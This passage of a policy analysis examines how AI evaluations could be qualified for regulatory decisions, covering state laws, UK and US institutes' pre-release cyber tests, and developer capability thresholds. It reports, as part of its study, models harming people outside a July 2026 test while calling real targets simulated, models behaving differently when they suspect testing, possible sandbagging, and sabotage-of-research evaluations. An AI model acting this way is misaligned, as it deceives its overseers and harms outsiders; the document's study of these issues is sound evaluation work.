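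The department must consider whether companies can work out in advance if the law will apply to them, how complicated this is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The first two factors favour compute over a capability score. The third favours a capability score, because anyone with access to a released model can evaluate it, but only its developer knows exactly how much compute went into it.

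The department could also use an evaluation in the review without writing one into the law. The definition is supposed to cover models at the frontier of AI development, so officials could run one set of benchmarks on models above and below 10²⁶ operations and report how many of the most capable ones fall below the threshold. This context of use could tolerate some error, because a wrong score for one model would slightly distort a recommendation that legislators could reject, and would not by itself change any company's duties.

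### New York's rulemaking power and testing centre

The New York office that administers the RAISE Act can issue rules, and Cooley notes that SB 53 has no equivalent power. The office may also consider extra reporting or publication requirements that help safety and transparency. It could therefore try to make every large developer publish its results on one qualified evaluation. It would have a weaker case for blocking releases based on those results, since the legislature repealed the clause that came closest to this.

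New York's AI oversight office is still small. It got its first full-time employee in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

On 10 November the state announced a separate body that will test models, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research. News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026) reports that the center will be based at Binghamton University and use computing power from Empire AI, a state research initiative. The center's researchers will study whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them and whether they can produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). Shanklin's *New York Will Independently Test AI Models* (2026)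 describes the center's job as checking companies' work instead of relying on what they say about it.

The RAISE Act does not require developers to give the centre access to their models, and it attaches no legal consequence to the centre's results. Without the developer's help, the centre could test a released model much as a customer would, with the safeguards on. Such a test could challenge a claim that the safeguards are hard to break, but it would reveal less about the model's underlying ability. If the centre's result contradicted a company's published risk assessment, the attorney general might have grounds to investigate the company for a false statement. A qualified evaluation would strengthen the attorney general's case, as it would strengthen the European Commission's in a dispute over a fine.

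### Transparency and verification

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends the general design of SB 53. Governments that act too early may lock in bad policies, and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies verify the claims. They conclude that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

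California's SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services reports to review, but no power to test a model or inspect a developer's records. The state therefore currently relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report, and it needs better evaluations. Illinois has gone further by requiring audits, but its auditors will also need tests they can defend.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, puts more emphasis on restraint. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a strong argument against writing a benchmark and a passing score into a statute, which legislators might take a year to amend, but a weaker one against optional qualification, which an authority could withdraw without new legislation. Transparency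 is also more useful when readers know which published results they can rely on.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

In December 2025, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported. By March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to pass legislation displacing them. Cooley advised companies at the time that the California and New York laws would remain in force until Congress or the courts acted. As of early December, Congress does not appear to have overridden them.

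SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress replaced all three laws, an evaluation qualified only for an Illinois audit would no longer inform any regulatory decision. The Illinois Act also allows a developer to comply by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, provided that law requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's. Auditors could then face much the same question about a developer's thresholds, and the evidence behind a qualified evaluation would still be useful.

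## Testing by government institutes before a model is released

Two national institutes get access to AI models before release through voluntary agreements with developers. One is UK AISI, a research organisation within Britain's science department, and the other is a small centre at the US Commerce Department. They measure what the models can do, but the developer still decides whether to release them. No state law gives New York's new testing centre access to a model before release.

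### The US centre's changes of name

The US centre is part of the standards agency NIST and began as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the institute's first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST (2025) reported in June that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick planned to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

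The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their reports, websites and letters. The centre probably changed its name within the next two weeks, because Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on 12 October. Its tasks seem to have stayed much the same, since the list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely matches the part of the 2025 list that appears in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

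### How the institutes test

**Agreements.** UK AISI works with Anthropic and OpenAI, and its *Updates on AISI's work* also lists partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The US centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, which cover tests before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Some agreements also include research on test methods. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents the company's expertise as a way to improve government testing. That expertise may well improve the tests, but developers also learn how to pass the tests they help to design.

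Developers may give the US centre models with their safeguards reduced or removed. UK AISI can switch off the filters that normally block hacking requests, according to its *Incident Report*. Neither institute seems to have published a standard length for its tests. The EU code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most external tests, and the US executive order allows the government up to 30 days.

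The US centre focuses on cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical weapons. Its evaluations are unclassified, unlike the NSA's cyber benchmark. UK AISI studies similar risks, as well as persuasion, the strength of safeguards, and whether models copy themselves or sabotage research.

**Results.** The developer can discuss the findings with the testers and use them to repair its safeguards, but the public sees less of them. UK AISI publishes summaries of some tests, usually with success rates and a few limitations. The US centre has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and Congress began asking in August why its reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped appearing. The centre still issues advice on methods, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guide to studying how much AI helps people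 do dangerous things.

### Similar scores, different releases

In April 2026 UK AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which describes its tests of an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The testers first used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

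The testers then gave Mythos Preview "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker has to take over in 32 steps. UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment.

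Later that month UK AISI reported testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 95 short tasks and the same simulated networks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the two models as similarly skilled at cyber attacks.

| Version tested | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
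| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 in April, 3 of 10 in May | Not solved in April |

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 companies, according to The Decoder, whereas GPT-5.5 was already generally available when UK AISI published its results (Willison, 2026). OpenAI may have had good reasons for the wider release, such as more confidence in its safeguards. It is unclear whether UK AISI's findings influenced either company, and neither had to explain its decision to the institute.

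The simulated networks also had no active defenders, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them. A qualification based on these tests would have to be limited to the same conditions.

### Decisions that could follow from a test

In 2025, Lutnick said of the government's checks on models that "we're not going to regulate it". The House science committee has since advanced a bill to establish the US centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the centre became permanent, its tests could not be qualified until there was a decision for them to inform. The table compares three possibilities.

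| Question | Recommending a delay | Buying AI for government | Alerting a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The institute, but the developer may ignore it | The purchasing agency | The regulator that gets the alert |
| What quantity is measured? | Dangerous ability, and how well safeguards contain it | Security of the product as sold | Dangerous ability without safeguards |
| What result changes the decision? | High ability with weak safeguards | Failure to meet the purchasing standard | A score at or above a fairly low cut-off |
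| What follows for the developer? | Public pressure to wait | A lost or postponed contract | An inquiry |
| What does each kind of error cost? | A miss makes a dangerous launch look safe; a false alarm holds up a harmless model | A miss puts an insecure product in government offices; a false alarm excludes a sound one | A miss leaves the regulator unaware; a false alarm wastes its time |
| Does the evaluation settle the matter? | No, it supports advice | It could, as a minimum standard | No, the regulator investigates |

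To recommend delaying a release, the institute would need test results before launch, from a version close to the final model. It would also have to set its cut-off before seeing any scores. If it had published a rule, it would have had to treat Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 alike or show that one had better safeguards.

Procurement is closer to existing practice. NIST lists an agreement between the US centre and the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation for USAi, a platform that offers AI tools to federal agencies. But an agency buying a product needs to know whether outsiders can trick it into leaking data or following malicious instructions, with its safeguards on and the settings the agency will use. A score for hacking skill is little help in judging this, and a cyber defence team might even want a high one. The agency would also have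 to give every bidder the same test and repeat it after major updates.

To raise an alert, the institute could send its result to a body with legal powers, such as the EU's AI Office, or to the NSA, which could then run its classified benchmark. An alert could be based on a less accurate evaluation, like the proposed EU check on models below the compute threshold.

All three would change the terms on which developers now cooperate. A company that hands over an unreleased model with its filters off may stop doing so, or could submit a weaker version, if the result can delay the model's launch or start an investigation. The European Commission could then use its legal right to test a model, but neither institute appears to have such a right. The problem is smallest in procurement because companies that want the contract have a reason to take the test.

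### Choosing a cut-off

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's ability. Suppose the regulator wants to hear about any model that would complete "The Last Ones" 30 per cent of the time in the long run, but not about a model that would succeed only 5 per cent of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chances of an alert are:

| Rule for sending an alert | Model that succeeds 30% of the time | Model that succeeds 5% of the time |
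|---|---|---|
| At least 1 success in 10 attempts | 97% | 40% |
| At least 3 successes in 10 attempts | 62% | 1% |
| At least 6 successes in 40 attempts | 99% | 1% |

The first rule might be good enough for an alert, since a false alarm leads only to an inquiry. A public recommendation to delay release would need a rule closer to the third. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt, so 40 attempts could use four billion. A small institute with a few weeks' access might struggle to run that many attempts for every model and every kind of risk, and the US centre gets only $10 million a year.

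### Short access and unfinished models

Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit, and UK AISI expects that a larger budget would have raised its score. A failure therefore shows only that the model did not succeed with that budget and those tools, although a success does show that it has the ability. A qualified evaluation would have to fix the budget and the tools, and the institute would need a reason to think that real attackers could not use much larger budgets or much better tools.

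Some behaviour takes longer to appear than any test lasts. Before using Mythos Preview widely as an agent inside the company, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of whether it behaved as intended. The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A government institute with three or four weeks for testing would be more likely to find such behaviour than Anthropic's reviewers were, but it could not reproduce months of use by thousands of people.

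The model can also change after the test. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which took over "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts instead of three. That difference could be luck, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of 7 to 65 per cent, and six in ten with 26 to 88 per cent. But the newer version also solved "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts, which makes a real improvement more likely. If an institute had cleared the first version for release, it would have made that decision without testing the newer one.

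A regulator that treated the GPT-5.5 score as a measure of public risk would make the opposite error and overestimate the risk, unless attackers can easily get round the model's safeguards. Digital Today cautions that the results do not directly describe the public version, which may refuse an ordinary user's request to attack a network.

A qualification could deal with both problems by tying each result to one identified version. If the developer trained the model further, the institute would rerun a short set of the tasks on the final version and repeat the full evaluation if the score had risen. It would test the safeguards separately.

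### Models that recognise a test

Tests of behaviour are also limited because a model may act differently when it suspects it is being tested. In November 2025 UK AISI published a study of three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The testers made each model a research assistant in a simulated AI company and gave it chances to sabotage safety research. *Investigating models for misalignment* reports no sabotage, although two of the models, including the early Opus 4.5, often refused certain tasks. Testers can learn little from a refusal about what the model would have done if it had accepted.

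UK AISI also checked how realistic its simulation was. When the testers ran ordinary coding tasks through it, the models could not reliably tell the results from records of real use. When asked to compare the sabotage tests with real use, the models could still tell them apart, because of the tasks themselves rather than the simulated setting.

In a July 2026 test, an Anthropic model with open internet access took harmful actions against people outside the exercise. UK AISI later studied several models in simulated versions of the situation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that newer Anthropic models behaved better but were also more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. The improvement might therefore reflect better values, a better ability to spot tests, or both.

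A model's suspicion that it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. If the model thinks it is being judged, it may behave well and the test may miss a problem. False alarms can occur when a model thinks its targets are simulated and does things it would not do to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously in both cases, partly because some models also believe they are in a simulation during real use. The model in the July test had described its real targets as simulated.

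Capability tests are less affected than behaviour tests when a model suspects it is being tested, because testers ask the model to do its best. They understate its capability if it deliberately underperforms. Models can sometimes do this when prompted to, but by the end of 2025 UK AISI had no evidence of any doing so spontaneously. A capability evaluation is therefore the safer choice for a first qualification. Before qualifying a behaviour test, an authority should at least require testers to report how often models suspected they were being tested, and reject a result that shows no problems when that rate is high.

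UK AISI also changed its procedure because of the July test. Testers must now justify giving a model internet access, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard. This makes the tests safer, but a model may score lower if it can no longer download tools. If an authority had qualified the old procedure, UK AISI would need overlapping runs of the old and new procedures, as it would when replacing a benchmark.

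### Whether two institutes would get the same result

The British and American institutes have tested models together since 2024, when they examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber skills.

They also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2025 the network published a joint exercise on testing agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. It has since published a list of key practices and open questions, and its members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue that work.

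Shared methods make results easier to compare, but no one seems to have published a figure for how closely the institutes' results agree. A joint report cannot measure agreement if the teams pool their work and reach a single conclusion. Each institute would have to test the same version of a model separately, without seeing the other's scores, much as PathAI measured how often pathologists agreed on the same biopsy. Each would also need many more than ten attempts. UK AISI's April report gave GPT-5.5 two successes in ten attempts on "The Last Ones", and its May report gave three. A rule that triggered an alert at three successes would have cleared the model on the first result and flagged it on the second.

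## Developers' own capability thresholds

A company that receives a government institute's test results decides what to do about them under its own safety framework. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies that had published such frameworks. Most rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. A threshold comes with a decision and a consequence, so it looks like a ready-made context of use for an evaluation.

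### How three frameworks link ability to safeguards

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since 8 July. One of its thresholds, CB-1, covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections for these models, including classifiers that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways round them, and tighter security. Tests relevant to this threshold include expert red-teaming, virology tasks and human uplift studies.

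The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which appears to be the newest, has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI runs automated tests with score levels that indicate a model *may* have crossed a threshold. Experts then investigate further, and an internal safety group advises the company's leaders.

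**Google DeepMind.** Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) uses critical capability levels as its main thresholds. That month, Google DeepMind also added tracked capability levels in some domains. Under the September 2025 wording, a model reaches the first critical level for cyberattacks if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The cyberattack evaluations include hacking challenges. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its core tests early-warning evaluations and combines them with a broader assessment of the model and its risks. It also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

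### Tests that rule danger out

Testers measure parts of the work of building a biological weapon, such as figuring out why a virology experiment failed, because they can't ask volunteers to build one. A model that can't do these parts almost certainly can't help much with the whole, but one that can may still be of little use to an attacker, who also needs equipment, materials and practical skill.

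Testers therefore learn more from a low score than from a high one, as in the Illinois audit example. Suppose a test gives high scores to 99 of the 100 models that have crossed a threshold and to 540 of the 900 that have not. Only one of the 361 models with low scores has crossed it, compared with 99 of the 639 with high scores, so a high score is mainly a reason to examine a model more closely.

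Developers have treated high scores as warnings that a model may be near or past a critical capability level. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored high enough on hacking tests to set off an early warning. Google concluded that a later version might reach the critical level within months, and sped up its work on safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this judgment on internal evaluations and expert assessments.

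These tests stop working when models become good at all the parts. If 882 of the 900 harmless models in the example scored high, the test would clear only 18 of them. METR (2026) had this problem in June, when it used 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to find the upper limit of Claude Mythos 5's abilities. The model did too well for the tasks to set a limit. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to draw on other evidence, such as trends from earlier models.

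Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance. It stopped in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Since then it has relied on a broader argument about how far a model is from the capability threshold. In its current policy, Anthropic says it cannot yet give specific details in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is a serious objection to formal qualification, and Anthropic has more experience with these decisions than most regulators.

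Qualification might still work for the narrower job of ruling danger out. The context of use would be roughly this:

- **What it measures:** performance on tasks that a model would have to manage before it could reach the threshold.
- **Which models:** a near-final version with its safeguards off, tested with the best available tools and prompting.
- **Which decision:** whether the developer may conclude that the model is below the threshold and keep its existing safeguards.
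- **What result counts:** a score clearly below a cut-off fixed in advance. Any other score leaves the question open, and the developer adds safeguards or gathers more evidence.
- **When it expires:** once most new models score above the cut-off.
- **What it may not be used for:** showing that a model is dangerous, or that its safeguards work.

Three of Anthropic's decisions show how far real practice is from this.

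| Question | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | AI research, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What quantity is measured? | Help for people with basic training in making known weapons | Ability to replace rare experts in making new weapons | The pace of AI progress compared with the pace without AI's help |
| What result changes the decision? | One that leaves the threshold possible | No published score | A doubling, observed or expected |
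| What follows for the developer? | ASL-3 protections | Wider biological safeguards, largely in place already | More security, logging and outside review |
| What does each kind of error cost? | A miss gives novices dangerous help; a false alarm blocks legitimate questions | A miss helps a well-funded group; a false alarm restricts more biology research | A miss leaves fast progress without extra precautions; a false alarm brings their cost forward |
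| Does the evaluation settle the matter? | No, but it raised the doubt that did | No, experts judged the quality of the work | No, a forecast did |

### Claude Opus 4: unable to rule it out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 protections, which it had not applied to any earlier model. It had not established that Opus 4 was over the capability threshold for these protections, but it could not rule this out after running about ten kinds of biological test (*System card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4*, 2025).

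In one evaluation, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Average scores were 25 per cent for those with only the internet, 42 per cent for those with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63 per cent for those with Opus 4, about 2.5 times the internet group's result. Anthropic's analysis had treated an uplift of up to 2.8 times as acceptable and one of five times or more as unacceptable. Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, but close enough to be concerning. Sonnet 4, at about 1.7 times, was released with the standard protections.

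No test score triggered the decision automatically, but scores still mattered a great deal because the policy put the burden of proof on the company. The version then in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), committed the company not to deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and required it to show that a model was far enough from a threshold to do without them. If there was doubt, the stronger protections applied. That is sensible when a missed danger could kill many people and a false alarm mostly inconveniences biologists.

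### Whether biology scores predict help in a laboratory

Someone who can write a plan may still be unable to carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with practical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The laboratory tasks together modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

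Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, though this difference could also be due to chance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

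Benchmarks from the same period suggested a far larger effect. OpenAI's o3, a leading model in spring 2025, scored 43.8 per cent on the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025), a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions chosen to match their own specialities. However, a few months later, models of the same generation gave novices no clear advantage in laboratory work.

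The trial does not show that the models were harmless. With about 76 people in each group and so few finishing, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the completion rate from about 7 to at least about 22 per cent, so it could easily have missed a doubling. The models have also improved a lot since mid-2025, and people have had more practice in using them.

When the context of use is ruling out danger, a high benchmark score for a model that provides little real uplift is a tolerable false alarm. The harmful error would be a low score for a model that still helped novices succeed. Hong and colleagues could not test for this error because the models of mid-2025 already scored high. To validate a benchmark for ruling out danger, researchers would have to repeat the expensive laboratory trial with weaker models. A trial with novices would also provide little evidence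 about Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns trained teams.

### Claude Mythos 5.2: below the higher biology threshold

That threshold, CB-2, covers models that can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The policy describes a well-funded team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

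Anthropic has found the CB-2 threshold harder to apply with each generation. In June 2026 it judged Mythos 5 to be below the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had led Anthropic to place Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

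For Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, Anthropic had people work with the model on two tasks, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

- Graders thought it would take 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model. The figure for Opus 5.5 had been 8.4.
- Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without it.
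- No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research of little relevance and overrating the novelty of small changes.

The first two results suggest that the model saves experts a lot of time, and the other two suggest that it can't yet replace the best of them. Anthropic gave more weight to the failures. This fits the ruling-out pattern, since a low feasibility score is evidence that the model is below the threshold. But the teams also had significant trouble with the software and tools around the model. A low score caused by faulty tools is very weak evidence that the model is below the threshold, as DeepSeek-R1's unfinished answers showed in the EU benchmark study.

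Anthropic also did not say what score would have changed its decision. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks for that score, and doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Without a cut-off, an authority could not qualify the evaluation, because it would have no rule whose error rate it could check.

The evidence also depends heavily on human-run evaluations. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, notes this reliance and found no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026. Human trials are probably more realistic than benchmarks, but they are slow, and small groups of specialists may differ between trials.

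The finding had less practical effect than it might seem. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two share an underlying model, but Fable has strong biological and cyber safeguards, and organisations must apply to use Mythos. Anthropic had already expanded its biological safeguards for Fable 5. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* uses that earlier case to argue that companies make many of their decisions in the grey area below a threshold, and proposes warning levels there based on which obstacles a model removes. A ruling-out test would suit a warning level better than CB-2, because the consequences of a wrong result are less serious.

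### AI research: a threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research does not need any single model to be dangerous. Anthropic considers it met in either of two situations:

- its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost
- it observes *or expects* AI progress at double the normal rate, and automation may plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

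Doubling here means two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms together normally improve models ninefold a year, a doubled rate would improve them 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because progress need not speed up in proportion.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse, and noted that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

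In August, the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) stated that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR found that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be over two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

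METR also made its own estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models, after eleven weeks with unusual access to the company's staff and data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's overall estimate for well-specified tasks was about 2, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

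Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

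These figures are too imprecise for a threshold of exactly two. Treating the confidence interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40 per cent chance that the true figure is two or more. The wording of the threshold also matters. In September, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 reported no sustained "AI-attributable 2× acceleration", which, read literally, would require AI alone to double the pace. The policy's threshold is easier to meet because it requires only that the total pace double and that AI plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase. For example, if progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI explains 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times.

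On 9 November, the system card for Mythos 5.2 again treated the threshold as not met, a decision Mowshowitz strongly disputes. METR (2026) had found the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

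The two statements may be consistent, since a system card covers one model and the filing was forward-looking. Still, it is hard to see what new test result could have changed the answer in a day. The answer changed because of a forecast, with benchmark trends as part of the background. An authority could qualify an index for measuring past acceleration, with fixed rules for choosing benchmarks and handling uncertainty. It could not qualify a forecast in the same way, because nobody can check a forecast against a reference standard until the outcome is known.

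The declaration's consequences are also somewhat unclear. Under the policy, a model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", and any heavily redacted risk report covering such a model must go to an outside reviewer. If Anthropic met the threshold because of models it expects to build, it may not yet have a highly capable model to which this requirement would apply.

### Policies their authors can rewrite

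This gives some support to the argument that a private policy cannot supply a regulatory context of use. People rely on a qualified tool because its stated use stays the same until the regulator changes it. But a developer can change the threshold, tests and safeguards in its own policy, and then judge its own model against the revised policy.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy included a commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that a careful developer that paused while others continued could leave the world less safe. The current policy still promises delays in certain cases, such as when Anthropic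 clearly has a lead in highly capable models.

Some changes came shortly before an important decision. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the Opus 4 release, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It revised CB-2 on 26 May 2026, two weeks before METR published its findings on Mythos 5. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the old wording referred to help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and that Anthropic called the new wording a clarification. Anthropic also changed its AI research threshold in April and again in July. OpenAI has made similar changes. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk.

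None of this proves bad faith. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, its board has to approve them, and it admits that the AI research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Regulators also revise contexts of use when they learn more, but unlike Anthropic, the FDA does not sell the products it evaluates.

The California, New York and Illinois laws penalise large developers that don't follow their own published frameworks, and the EU code holds its signatories to a similar document. Defenders of using these policies can therefore argue that they are no longer purely voluntary, but the binding text may not be the one with the familiar thresholds. Anthropic handles legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate document for its duties in California and the EU, although it calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation and says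 that some of its internal practices go beyond the law. A developer's duty to follow its own policy is also weaker when it can amend that policy.

A regulator could copy the wording of a company's threshold into its own context of use, add a date and a cut-off, and qualify an evaluation for that context. If the company later rewrote its policy, the evaluation's qualified use would stay the same. Anthropic may not object in principle, since its policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

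## Approving or blocking a model under proposed laws

A drug company cannot sell a new drug until a regulator approves it. If a public body had the same power over frontier models, developers would no longer have the final say on releasing them, and an evaluation could determine whether anyone gets to use a model. So far, this power exists mainly in proposals.

### Countries that already require something similar

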